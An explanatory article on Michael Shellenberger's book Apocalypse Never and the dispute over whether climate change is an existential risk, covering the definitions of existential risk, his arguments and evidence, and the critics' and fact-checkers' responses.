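# Apocalypse Never and the dispute over whether climate change is an existential risk

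## The book, its author and the meanings of "existential"

*Apocalypse Never* is a book by Michael Shellenberger, an American environmental campaigner and writer, about climate change and other environmental fears. Shellenberger accepts that human activity is warming the planet, but argues that this will not end the world and that saying it will does harm. The book came out in June 2020, after nearly two years in which activists, politicians and newspapers had often presented climate change as a threat to civilisation or to human survival. Critics call this alarmism; a more neutral term is catastrophic framing.

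Both sides of the dispute tend to treat separate questions as one. Climate change could be a grave problem without being able to wipe out humanity. Whether frightening people about it leads them to act is a separate question that facts about the climate can't settle. The word "existential" adds to the confusion because philosophers use it narrowly, while politicians use it for almost anything very bad.

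### Shellenberger before the book

Shellenberger started out in public relations. His firms challenged Nike over its labour practices and advised the Sierra Club, a large American conservation group, as the ecological economist Sam Bliss recounts in *The Stories Michael Shellenberger Tells* (2020), a critical review of the book. In 2004 he and a fellow campaigner, Ted Nordhaus, published "The Death of Environmentalism", an essay that blamed the movement for its own failures. The two then founded the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in California, and in 2007 brought out a book, *Break Through*, in which they accused environmentalists of hostility to science, technology and economic progress. People who worry about feeding their children will not care much about polar bears, they argued, in the summary of a more sympathetic reviewer in Scientific American's *Does Optimism on Climate Change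 Make You Pro-Trump?*

This outlook is called ecomodernism, the view that technology and growth spare nature. Bliss describes two ways ecomodernists expect this to happen. People substitute manufactured or mined materials for harvested ones, as when plastic replaced tortoiseshell and ivory, or coal and oil replaced firewood. They also concentrate farming and industry on less land and leave the rest alone. Both take a great deal of energy, which helps explain why nuclear power is so prominent in Shellenberger's later work.

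Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus organised *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* in 2015 and parted soon afterwards over their different visions. Shellenberger left the Breakthrough Institute and set up Environmental Progress, which campaigns to keep nuclear plants open. In 2018 he ran for governor of California as a Democrat and won 0.5% of the vote. By the time *Apocalypse Never* appeared, he had turned against wind and solar power and had spent sixteen years telling fellow environmentalists that they were mistaken.

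### The twelve years

The claims that the book answers date mostly from 2018 and 2019. Many go back to an October 2018 special report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, on what it would take to hold warming to 1.5 degrees. Warming here means the rise in global average surface temperature above the 1850-1900 level, in degrees Celsius. The IPCC (2018) announced that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals from the air.

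The IPCC also compared 1.5 degrees of warming with 2 degrees. At 1.5 degrees, sea level would rise 10 centimetres less by 2100. The Arctic Ocean would be free of sea ice in summer about once a century, instead of at least once a decade. Coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90%, whereas virtually all would be lost at 2 degrees. These losses are serious and grow as warming increases, but the IPCC did not name a date or temperature at which civilisation would fail.

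Headline writers made it sound more like a countdown. *The Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". *Why I Believe Climate Change Is Not the End of the World*, an extract from Shellenberger's book, begins with two others: *The New York Times* on a "Strong Risk of Crisis as Early as 2040" and *The Washington Post* on "Just Over a Decade to Get Climate Change Under Control".

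In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic congresswoman from New York, told an interviewer that young people understood that "the world is going to end in 12 years" unless something was done about climate change. The day before, President Trump had joked that the cold weather called for some "good old fashioned Global Warming". CNN's *Fact-checking Trump, AOC climate claims* (2019) treated the two remarks as extremes, each of which gave the other side something to attack. ThinkProgress, a progressive news site, replied that Ocasio-Cortez had made "the exact same point as the IPCC". That is hard to accept, because the IPCC had set out what a particular target required, and missing a target is not the same as the world ending.

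Several climate scientists interviewed for Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019) objected to the deadline. Kate Marvel of NASA said that climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off — it's a slope we slide down". Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University feared that a deadline might make people relax, since twelve years can seem a long time. Shellenberger presents the scientists' comments as reactions to Ocasio-Cortez, but according to Axios they were talking about the rigid timetable in general. When Marvel did discuss Ocasio-Cortez, she partly agreed with her, saying that the decisions of the next decade would determine how bad climate change gets.

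Greta Thunberg, the Swedish school striker, told the British Parliament in April 2019 that around 2030 humanity would be in a position to set off "an irreversible chain reaction beyond human control", which would most likely end civilisation as we know it. In her next sentence she said this would happen unless society had by then made permanent and unprecedented changes, including a cut of at least 50% in carbon dioxide emissions. Shellenberger quotes the warning without this condition and joins it to a line about wanting people to panic that does not come from this speech. He turns a conditional warning into an unconditional prediction, though the warning is very strong even with the condition.

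Three months later, in her *Speech at the National Assembly in Paris*, Thunberg (2019) was more careful, saying that the world "will not end in 11 years" but might, on current trends, pass a number of tipping points by about 2030. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing on its own, often irreversibly.

The Paris speech also shows how climate deadlines are calculated. The calculation starts from a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit for a given chance of staying below a given level of warming. On the IPCC's figures, the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes from the start of 2018 and keep a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 degrees. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget would run out around the start of 2028. A budget of 580 billion tonnes, which gives only an even chance, would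 last until late 2031. The often-cited year 2030 falls between these dates, which depend on the warming limit and the odds chosen.

Thunberg had a reliable source for her carbon budget, but not for her claim that civilisation would probably end once it ran out. Gavin Schmidt, who led NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told Axios that "nothing special happens when the 'carbon budget' runs out" and that the harm from emissions keeps increasing.

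### Billions dead

Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement founded in 2018, predicted the most deaths. In August 2019 Roger Hallam, one of its founders, spoke on the BBC of the "slaughter, death, and starvation of 6 billion people this century" and said the science predicted this.

The figure comes from a misquotation. In May 2019 *The Guardian* quoted Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, as doubting that a world four degrees warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". Subtracting a billion from the world's population at the time leaves more than six billion. Extinction Rebellion's *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020) acknowledges that the journalist had misheard "eight" as "a". Rockström had said it was difficult to see how such a world could accommodate eight billion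 people, or maybe even half of that. *The Guardian* corrected the quotation in late November 2019. Shellenberger, who interviewed Rockström for the book, says his own email alerted Rockström to the mistake.

Even with the correction, Rockström doubted that the planet could support four billion people at four degrees of warming. He called this his expert judgement and told Shellenberger that he had not seen a study of food production at that temperature. His judgement concerned how many people the Earth could support and was not a forecast of deaths. It applies only if warming reaches four degrees, which depends partly on future emissions. Climate researchers use emissions scenarios in their models, which are assumed paths of future greenhouse gas emissions rather than forecasts.

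Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* asked four scientists about the claim of six billion deaths, and none of them agreed that science predicts it. Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher at the University of California, Davis, found it hard to imagine food shortages killing more than "tens of millions or, at most, the low hundreds of millions". Patrick Brown of San Jose State University said that projections of lower crop yields are commonly misread. They usually compare a warmer future with one without climate change, not with today's harvests, so a projected loss need not mean less food than people have now.

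The fourth opinion came from Peter Kalmus, a data scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He called Hallam's number speculative but thought it just as speculative to rule it out, because climate change might help bring about a war, possibly a nuclear one. Kerr had considered only food supply, a direct risk, meaning one in which climate change does harm through heat, hunger or flooding. Kalmus had in mind an indirect risk, in which climate change worsens something else that then does the harm. Nobody has a good way to quantify indirect risks, which weakens the case for Hallam's confidence as much as the case for saying there is no danger.

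Figures of this size have continued to circulate since the correction. Hallam has since helped to found a campaign called "4 Billion Dead", based on what he describes as an insurance industry analysis of three degrees of warming. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the geographer David Armstrong McKay traced the number to the appendix of a 2025 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. Its authors had filled in a sample risk dashboard with hypothetical values, which they labelled illustrative and "not a prediction". One author confirmed to Armstrong McKay that the death tolls were not based on any specific scientific analysis.

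### Extinction, collapse and catastrophe

Six billion deaths would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would not be extinction, since around two billion people would remain. Describing such an event accurately requires more exact terms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in its technical sense. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. Victims can recover from an endurable disaster or learn to cope with it, while a terminal one destroys or permanently cripples them. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

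Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted by Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) names three ways to lose that potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which no recovery is possible, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. On this view, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that humanity must die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it happens early.

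Climate researchers have found this awkward to work with, because nobody can say what counts as humanity's potential without first deciding what is valuable. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper that calls for more research on the worst climate outcomes, therefore sets "existential risk" aside and provides its own working definitions. The table gives most of them, shortened.

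| Term | Meaning in Kemp and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Warming of 3 degrees or more by 2100 |
| Societal collapse | Political fragmentation or state failure, with a fairly rapid, lasting and large loss of capital and of the society's identity; deaths and illness may rise steeply |
| Global decimation risk | The probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of vital global systems such as food, within years or decades |
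| Global catastrophic risk | The same, with a loss of 25% |
| Extinction risk | The probability that humanity dies out within a given period |
| Extinction threat | Anything that plausibly adds a significant amount to extinction risk |
| Systemic risk | The potential for single failures to spread until a whole system fails |
| Latent risk | A risk that lies dormant under some conditions and becomes active under others |
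| Societal fragility | The potential for smaller damage to spiral into global catastrophe or extinction, through weaknesses in society and poor responses |
| Endgame territory | Levels of warming and fragility at which climate change would probably qualify as an extinction threat |

Kemp and colleagues admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% of the world's population to mark a loss with historical precedents, and 25% to mark a loss without any. In a world of eight billion people, those thresholds are 800 million and two billion deaths. They also distinguish a risk from a threat. Something can be an extinction threat even if it couldn't kill everyone by itself, as long as it makes the other dangers appreciably worse.

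An event can meet one of these definitions and not another. If the sea made an island state uninhabitable and its people moved abroad, the loss would be terminal for that nation, in Bostrom's sense, but it would be neither a global catastrophe nor an existential one. A famine that killed a tenth of humanity would reach the decimation threshold and fall well short of the catastrophic one, and the survivors could presumably carry on. If states failed across the world, a third of humanity died, and the survivors rebuilt over the following centuries, that would be a societal collapse and a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. If the survivors never rebuilt, it would be existential even though people still existed.

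### What politicians mean by it

Politicians rarely use the word in this sense. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called climate change an "existential threat", a phrase that Kemp and colleagues cite just before they complain of unclear terminology. When Republicans mocked her twelve-year claim, Ocasio-Cortez explained herself in a tweet that The Stream's *Ocasio-Cortez’s Climate Alarm Isn’t Shocking* reproduces: "climate change is an existential threat: 3,000 Americans died in Hurricane María." Regardless of how much climate change strengthened that storm, a hurricane that kills 3,000 people is a disaster for Puerto Rico but has no bearing on whether humanity survives. Her spokesman told Axios, "We can quibble about the phraseology, whether it's existential or cataclysmic," but said the harm was already there. The Washington Times (2019) reported that in May 2019 she complained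 about Republicans who had taken the twelve years literally.

In speech of this kind, "existential" often means "very grave" or "fatal to some communities", so two people can appear to disagree about whether climate change is an existential threat and both be right. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira, whom Shellenberger quotes, says that "climate change does not threaten human extinction". A minister from a low-lying atoll can accept that and still call climate change an existential threat to the nation.

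Some people also make the opposite mistake and take "not existential" to mean "not serious". Bostrom classed "moderate global warming" as an endurable risk, but he warned against taking "endurable" to mean acceptable. A world war fought with conventional weapons would also count as endurable. Bostrom listed a runaway greenhouse effect, of the kind that may have happened on Venus, last among his named routes to extinction, which he ranked roughly by probability.

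## Shellenberger's argument

Shellenberger launched the book with an essay, *On Behalf Of Environmentalists, I Apologize For The Climate Scare* (Quillette, 2020), in which he apologised for thirty years of what he called fear-mongering. The essay summarises the book in three claims: that climate change will not end the world, that it is "not even our most serious environmental problem", and that people who say otherwise do harm.

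Shellenberger does not dispute the physics of warming, but he disputes that it will ruin civilisation. According to Science Feedback's *Article by Michael Shellenberger mixes accurate and inaccurate claims*, scientists who reviewed his essay found both accurate and inaccurate claims. The book is more careful, and even Bliss, a hostile reviewer, found it more nuanced than the essay.

### Why he expects civilisation to survive

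Shellenberger repeatedly argues that climate change matters but other things matter more. He responds to a critical review by the scientist Peter Gleick in *Bad science and bad ethics in Peter Gleick’s Review of “Apocalypse Never”*. He insists that he never denied a link between warming and extreme weather, but argues that development and preparation "massively outweigh" it. He says that a hurricane strengthened by climate change is not a disaster if it hurts nobody.

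His main evidence is the 92% fall in deaths from natural disasters, from 5.4 million in the 1920s to 0.4 million in the 2010s. World population nearly quadrupled over that period, so the average person's risk fell by about 98%. In *Testimony of Michael D. Shellenberger* (2020), his January statement to the House science committee, he explained that he totaled deaths by decade to keep any single terrible year from distorting the comparison. He credits wealth for the improvement. A hurricane that kills nobody in Florida can kill thousands in Haiti, because Florida has solid buildings, good forecasts and emergency services.

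Shellenberger attributes the rise in dollar damage to coastal development, citing Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado. Miami Beach had one high-rise in 1926 and dozens by 2006, so the same storm would now hit far more buildings. Pielke and his colleagues estimated what each past hurricane season would have cost if it had struck today's American coast. They put the 1926 season at $200 billion and the 2005 season, which included Hurricane Katrina, at $145 billion. With this adjustment, the upward trend disappeared. Shellenberger also reports that the IPCC had not attributed any trend in adjusted losses to climate change, though it had not ruled out a role.

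Shellenberger treats fire the same way. He argues that more Californians live near flammable shrubland, where people start all the fires, and that a century of firefighting has let wood pile up in the forests. Jon Keeley of the US Geological Survey, his main authority on this, also told him that spring and summer temperatures since 1960 explain half the year-to-year variation in Sierra Nevada fires. Shellenberger includes that concession in the book, but in the essay he says that wood fuel and houses, not climate change, explain the worsening fires in California and Australia.

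Shellenberger says farmers already grow enough food for ten billion people, about 25% more than the world needs, and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) expects output to rise by another 30% by 2050. Better technology alone could raise yields in sub-Saharan Africa by 40%. He says that technology makes more difference than climate in all the FAO's scenarios, so farmers' access to tractors, irrigation and fertiliser will matter more than how far the temperature rises.

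He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who found that famines come mostly from war, oppression and failures of distribution rather than from a lack of food. This finding supports Shellenberger's case that lower yields need not mean mass starvation, but it also makes the surplus less reassuring, since on Sen's account people can starve while there is plenty of food.

Shellenberger expects economic growth to absorb the remaining damage. The IPCC projected in its fourth assessment that the world economy would be three to six times larger by 2100, and he reports that coping with four degrees of warming would cost 4.5% of that economy. An economy that tripled and then lost 4.5% would still be almost 2.9 times its original size.

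### The Dutch and the rising sea

Sea level rose 19 centimetres between 1901 and 2010. Shellenberger gives the IPCC's upper estimates for 2100 as 66 centimetres in a medium scenario and 83 in a high one. He argues that even if those estimates are far too low, the sea rises slowly enough for people to adapt. A third of the Netherlands lies below sea level, in places by seven metres, yet the country grew rich. Dutch engineers are now advising Bangladesh.

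Reason's sympathetic review, *The Global Environmental Apocalypse Has Been Canceled*, supports the comparison with income figures. The Dutch had an income of about $6,000 a head when they began their large programme of sea defences after the flood of 1953. If Bangladesh's economy keeps growing at 7% a year, its income will reach about $10,000 a head by 2050. Bangladesh has already built more than 3,500 miles of walls and dikes. The reviewer concedes that Bangladeshis could spend the money on something else if the sea were not rising.

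Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton scientist and IPCC author, was much less confident. *The Atlantic* had quoted him as saying that a rise of 2 feet 9 inches by 2100 would be "an unmanageable problem". When Shellenberger rang him, he said the reporter had got the number wrong and that it should have been 1.1 metres (3 feet 7 inches), from a 2019 IPCC report. That is well above the 83 centimetres Shellenberger uses as his high estimate, which comes from a 2013 IPCC report.

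Shellenberger asked why Bangladesh could not do what the Dutch had done. Oppenheimer answered that the Dutch had neglected their dikes through two world wars and a depression, and modernised them only after the 1953 flood killed more than 2,500 people. "Most of humanity will not be able to avail itself of that luxury," he said. He added that people elsewhere would put buildings on stilts or retreat inland, and Bangladeshis might try to get into India.

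Shellenberger objected that millions of small farmers move to cities every year, and asked whether "unmanageable" did not suggest a permanent breakdown. Oppenheimer said he meant a situation in which people lose their livelihoods and control over their lives, and some die. He allowed that societies recover from disasters, "but the people who died didn't recover". Shellenberger concludes that Oppenheimer was describing the kind of trouble that already occurs and passes, like the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina. That is a fair reading of some of Oppenheimer's answers, but it omits another, in which he said that with a rise of nearly four feet "we wouldn't be able to maintain societal function around the world".

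### What the IPCC leaves out, and how warm it will get

Shellenberger also argues that no IPCC report contains an apocalyptic scenario or describes a rich country turning into a "climate hell". He expects roads, power grids and flood defences in rich countries to keep working even under the most severe warming.

He sometimes overstates this point. He told Jan Jekielek, host of American Thought Leaders, that the IPCC "doesn't predict anybody dying from climate change in the future". Within weeks, in a second *Testimony of Michael D. Shellenberger* (2020), he told another committee of Congress that, according to the IPCC, further warming will probably raise the risk of death from heatwaves, fires and some infections. He added that the IPCC was comparing the future with a hypothetical one without climate change. Total deaths from a disease can therefore fall even if warming makes it deadlier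 than it would otherwise have been, as he expects with malaria.

His forecast of warming makes survival more plausible. He thinks temperatures will probably peak between two and three degrees above the pre-industrial level, not at four. Europe's emissions in 2018 were 23% below those of 1990, and American emissions fell 15% between 2005 and 2016, helped by cheap natural gas, which produces about half as much carbon dioxide as coal. Emissions in poorer countries should also fall once those countries are rich enough. The International Energy Agency by then expected emissions in 2040 to be lower than in almost all the IPCC's scenarios.

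### Bernadette's sweet potatoes

In December 2014 Shellenberger went to the eastern Congo to learn how using wood for fuel affects people and wildlife. He describes the country as a place to see the end of the world up close. Wars in the 1990s and 2000s had killed three to five million people, mostly through disease and starvation, and militias were still murdering villagers with machetes. Nine in ten Congolese cooked with wood or charcoal. The country's nearly 92 million people shared as much electricity as a city of one million needs in a rich country.

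Shellenberger met Mamy Bernadette Semutaga near Virunga National Park. She was 25 and had seven children. She had married at 15 and told him she had never lived in happiness. Baboons had eaten her sweet potatoes the night before, and she showed him the holes where the crop had been. Her neighbours said they would go to prison if they killed the animals, even on their own land. His guide gave her money to make up for the lost crop.

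Shellenberger agrees that Bernadette is more vulnerable to climate change than he is, but says she is also more vulnerable to today's weather, disease, armed men and baboons. He argues that whether her house floods in future will depend mainly on whether the Congo builds dams and drains and whether she can afford a stronger house. He therefore thinks campaigners mislead people when they invoke someone like her without saying that what happens to her children will depend mostly on economic growth.

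He also uses the Congo to answer the idea that a changing climate will bring war and chaos. The country is rich in land, minerals and forests, while Japan has few resources and is at peace. He quotes a research team's 2019 finding that climate had affected armed conflict within countries but that poverty and weak government mattered substantially more.

He later told Foht in a 2021 interview, *Nuclear Dread as Memento Mori*, that he had kept Bernadette in the foreground so readers would feel the moral case for development as well as follow the numbers. Her story is a convincing illustration of what makes people vulnerable, since a better-off farmer could lose a crop and still feed the children. But the Congo stayed poor despite enormous resources and decades in which to develop, so if growth is what protects people, some of those who need it most may not get it.

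### The argument with Rockström

Shellenberger learned from television that activists were claiming billions would die. In October 2019 Sarah Lunnon, a spokeswoman for Extinction Rebellion, cited scientists on the BBC's *Newsnight* who doubted that a world four degrees warmer could support even a billion people. Myles Allen, a climate scientist sitting beside her, would not endorse a figure of six billion deaths. He guessed that the activists were thinking of people's responses to climate change as much as climate change itself.

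Lunnon's source was the *Guardian*'s misquotation of Johan Rockström, whom Shellenberger then interviewed by phone. Shellenberger treats even the corrected remark, which was about how many people the planet could support, as a prediction of four billion deaths. Rockström gives more of his reasons in a column Shellenberger wrote shortly after the interview, reprinted by Eurasia Review as *Why Climate Alarmism Hurts Us All*. He said that half the Earth's surface would be uninhabitable, people would have to migrate towards the poles, and heatwaves and rising seas would add further shocks.

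Rockström had seen no study of food production at four degrees. According to Shellenberger, two of Rockström's colleagues at Potsdam had helped to write one, and it showed that food production could increase even with four or five degrees of warming. But the passage he quotes in the column compares the damage that climate change does to farming with the damage from climate policies, such as higher energy prices and the use of farmland to grow fuel, and finds that the policies do more harm. According to the study, this "would probably hold" up to 2080 and under RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario then in common use. This comparison does not show how many people a four-degree world could feed.

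Shellenberger still has the stronger case on the narrower point, because Rockström had made an extraordinary claim about the fate of billions and could not name a study of food supply to support it. But Shellenberger goes too far in a more recent article when he says he "debunked" Rockström in 2020, since he had no estimate for such a world either.

### Tipping points

Even if warming turns out to be moderate, tipping points remain a worry. Shellenberger considers several in his January testimony and judges each too slow or too unlikely to threaten civilisation. The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by seven metres, but would take a thousand years to disappear. He says that, on the IPCC's figures, even six degrees of warming would melt only a tenth of it in four or five centuries. The IPCC considered it very unlikely that the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which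 carries heat northwards, would shut down before 2100.

For his column, Shellenberger also interviewed Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter, the lead author of a 2019 comment in *Nature* that warned of a cascade of tipping points. The article said that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet "might have passed a tipping point", but then described what would follow "when" it collapsed. Shellenberger asked whether Lenton meant "when". Lenton said he could not be sure, but "we can't rule out that it's on the way out". The IPCC had become less worried about dieback in the Amazon, but Lenton answered that most climate models had predicted a wetter forest while observations showed it drying. Another researcher, Justin Ritchie, counted eleven conditional statements in the article's four-paragraph account of the cascade and became less convinced.

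In the book, Shellenberger argues that many tipping-point scenarios are unscientific because each tipping point is so uncertain and the ways they might interact are so complex. He doesn't rule out a catastrophe, but says there is no evidence that one would be more likely or worse than an asteroid strike, a supervolcano or an unusually deadly flu. He argues that governments take reasonable precautions against those threats without remaking their economies, because an economic overhaul would leave them poorer and less able to deal with any disaster.

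An obvious weakness of the comparison is that emissions make tipping points more likely but have no effect on whether an asteroid hits the Earth. Shellenberger acknowledges that the risk of tipping points grows with temperature, and writes that this is a reason to keep temperatures low. By 2021 he had partly abandoned this position, telling Foht that some unknown catastrophe could happen "regardless of what carbon emissions are". He had also become more definite about the odds, ranking climate change below wars, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes in both probability and deaths. But if the science is too uncertain to support the alarming estimates, it can hardly support confidently ranking climate change last.

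### Worse problems than climate change

Shellenberger argues that climate change is not the most serious environmental problem. He names habitat loss and the direct killing of animals as bigger threats to wildlife. A 2019 report from the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, which Reason cites, supports him on this, ranking changes in land and sea use first among the causes of decline, exploitation second and climate change third. For people in poor countries, he names wood smoke, dirty water and lack of medical care as more serious threats.

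The book often returns to the idea that attention is scarce. Cato Institute's *Apocalypse Never*, another friendly review, points out that plastic straws make up less than 0.05% of the plastic that reaches the ocean each year. Shellenberger worries that the fuss about plastic distracts people from threats to sea life that they could more easily reduce, and he thinks the fuss about climate change does the same on a larger scale.

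How persuasive this argument is depends on whether one considers present or future harm. Habitat loss and smoke from cooking do more harm than climate change today, but someone who cares most about the year 2100 could accept all of Shellenberger's evidence and still put climate change first. Climate change is also a serious threat to the world's wildlife, even though it ranks third among the causes of wildlife loss.

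### Frightened children

Lauren Jeffrey was a 17-year-old student in Milton Keynes when a science teacher said that climate change could be apocalyptic. She researched the subject and felt anxious for two months. One of her friends decided that they had ten years left to live. Jeffrey eventually concluded that both deniers and doomsayers were spreading misinformation, and posted seven videos online, including an open letter to Extinction Rebellion.

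Shellenberger pairs her story with a survey in which one in five British children reported nightmares about climate change. He also describes a talk in which an Extinction Rebellion activist, Rupert Read, told schoolchildren, some as young as ten, to ask what they would do "if" they grew up. Shellenberger has a personal stake, since his teenage daughter's friends were frightened too.

In the book, he says that studies find alarmism is adding to anxiety and depression. He was more careful before Congress, saying that such claims "may be contributing" to them. He also told Congress that 70% of American teenagers call anxiety and depression a major problem, but that figure does not show that climate change is the reason.

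When asked whether some exaggeration might be justified if it got people to act, Shellenberger told the science committee that it was unethical and had also failed. He gave the example of a UN official who said in 1989 that governments had ten years to solve the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. Thirty years of such warnings had produced neither a binding treaty nor an economy-wide limit on American emissions. In the book, he says the official predicted catastrophes for the year 2000. But in Shellenberger's own paraphrase of the official, 2000 was the deadline for reversing the warming, not the date of the predicted floods.

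### Nuclear power, gas and the poor

Shellenberger argues that people who really feared the end of the world would welcome whatever cuts emissions fastest. Yet Thunberg, Ocasio-Cortez and the writer Bill McKibben oppose natural gas and nuclear power, which he credits with most of the fall in rich countries' emissions.

Shellenberger bases his case for nuclear power on energy density, the energy in a given weight of fuel. Coal holds about twice as much as wood, and uranium about a million times as much as coal. Denser fuels need less mining and less land, so he sees progress as a move from wood and dung through coal, oil and gas to uranium. He supports replacing coal with gas but opposes using gas to replace a nuclear plant.

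California's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, produced 18.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 on 0.74 square kilometres. The state's Topaz solar farm produced 1.3 terawatt-hours on 20 square kilometres, so it needed about 380 times as much land for each unit of electricity. Solar and wind power also need backup when there is too little sun or wind, and Shellenberger attributes high electricity prices in Germany and California to this need. He contrasts Germany with France, which gets 72% of its electricity from nuclear plants, at a tenth of the carbon emissions and not much more than half the price.

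Closing nuclear plants also causes deaths, he told the House Oversight Committee in August. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut its reactors and burned fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose, and by one estimate at least 1,280 people died of cold over the next few years as a result. Air pollution from the replacement fuels killed thousands more.

Shellenberger, following the historian Spencer Weart, thinks people fear nuclear power because they have transferred their fear of nuclear weapons to power stations. When people tell him they are worried about waste or accidents, he told Foht, "it kind of sounds like you're talking about the bomb". This may well be true of some of them, but it lets him treat almost any objection as a symptom of that fear. Some objections have nothing to do with psychology. For example, WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, complains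 that he ignores what could happen if countries at war attacked several nuclear plants at once.

Shellenberger's own account of how fear of nuclear power arose also weakens the link between that fear and climate alarm. If the fear grew out of the bomb, and activists were spreading it in the 1960s, then predictions of climate catastrophe did not create it and at most failed to overcome it.

He makes a similar argument about poor countries. Thomas Malthus, the British economist, argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. Shellenberger says Malthus's modern followers first feared overpopulation, then took up climate change as a replacement when population growth slowed. He says their influence led the World Bank to shift from dams, roads and fertiliser to projects such as solar panels for villages, which in his view make poverty "sustainable" instead of ending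 it.

John Briscoe, a former World Bank engineer whom Shellenberger quotes, pointed out that farming's share of development aid fell from 20% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. Briscoe partly blamed environmental groups that had lobbied against irrigation. But the objections he recalled, that such projects damaged the environment and did not help the poor, do not depend on believing in a climate apocalypse.

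### A substitute religion

The last chapters are about motives. Shellenberger writes that environmentalism has become "the dominant secular religion of the educated, upper-middle-class elite", a line quoted in The Atlas Society's *Apocalypse Never*. He argues that people who no longer believe in God or an afterlife still need meaning, and that apocalyptic environmentalism supplies it. He says its followers repeat the stories of Genesis, in which humanity is expelled from a garden for its sins, and Revelation, in which the world is destroyed for those sins. He told Jekielek that many don't notice because nobody taught them the biblical stories.

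Shellenberger draws on terror management, the psychological study of how people deal with knowing that they will die. Some take comfort in seeing themselves as part of a great drama to save the world. The theory also answers a question that Tierney, in *‘Apocalypse Never’ Review*, considers central to the book, which is why activists keep promoting policies that harm both people and nature. If the struggle gives their lives meaning, a dull technical solution such as a reactor threatens to take that meaning away. Shellenberger would replace this faith with "environmental humanism", the view that human prosperity should come first and will spare nature.

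Shellenberger calls the belief in a coming apocalypse "supernatural", and told Foht that talk of tipping points "gets close to ectoplasm". But a belief can satisfy a spiritual need and also be true. The religion thesis might explain why someone clings to a prediction after the evidence has gone against it, though it can't show that the evidence has done so.

### What follows from his premises

The fall in disaster deaths shows that growing economies protected people faster than about one degree of warming endangered them. It does not set an upper limit on deaths at three degrees. To argue for such a limit, Shellenberger also needs to assume that protection will keep improving faster than the hazards increase. He has reasons for believing this, but the death figures cannot establish it, and the decay of the Dutch dikes through two wars and a depression is a reason to doubt it.

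The IPCC's reports describe no apocalypse, so activists should not have claimed the IPCC's authority for one. This absence would make an apocalypse very unlikely only if the IPCC had looked hard for such outcomes and found none. Rockström told Shellenberger that, as far as he knew, the IPCC had said nothing about how many people a much hotter world could feed.

If warming peaks between two and three degrees, predictions for a four-degree world lose most of their relevance. Shellenberger considers this the most likely outcome, but people worried about catastrophe are concerned with less likely ones. His forecast also depends on emissions continuing to fall, so it can't be a reason to stop cutting them, and he doesn't use it as one.

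Shellenberger's evidence is strongest against direct risks, which a richer society can cope with better. It bears much less on several harms arriving together, or on a war that climate change helps to start. Poverty has been found to cause more conflict than climate does, but climate could still make the worst conflicts somewhat more likely.

None of this settles whether alarm does harm. Frightening messages might have pushed governments to act even if Shellenberger is right that civilisation will survive, and telling a ten-year-old about the danger could be cruel even if he is wrong.

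## What scientists and reviewers said of the book, and his replies

Much of the argument in the summer of 2020 was about an essay Shellenberger wrote to promote the book. He published it on the *Forbes* website on 28 June, two days before the book came out, with a list of twelve "facts few people know". *Forbes* took it down within about a day for breaking a rule against self-promotion. Shellenberger said *Forbes* had censored him, and Quillette, Breitbart and the Daily Wire soon reprinted all or part of the essay.

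### The fact-check and the Facebook label

Climate Feedback, the climate branch of Science Feedback, collected comments from seven scientists and rated the essay's credibility "low". The scientists accepted some of its twelve claims, such as that cooking with wood is harmful and that the area of land used for meat is shrinking. They objected most to what Shellenberger wrote about disasters, fires and extinctions. One of them, Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, had written a blurb for the book's cover and, according to Bliss, sat on the board of Shellenberger's organisation, Environmental Progress.

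Science Feedback was one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, so its rating led Facebook to label copies of the essay "partly false" and show them to fewer people. Shellenberger (2020) called the label a form of censorship in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, and asked for an investigation.

The label then disappeared from the Daily Wire's copy, though it stayed on nearly identical excerpts elsewhere. Legum and Atkin, in *Fact-check of viral climate misinformation quietly removed from Facebook*, reported from internal company documents that Facebook's staff had judged the rating "supportable" and that the office of Mike Johnson, a Republican congressman, had asked why the essay did not count as opinion. Science Feedback's director said Facebook had not contacted him about the essay, and that he lifted the rating because the Daily Wire had added a link to the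 fact-check, a step he called "barely sufficient". The link was at the bottom of an article behind a paywall. Two of the scientists who had reviewed the essay objected to the removal.

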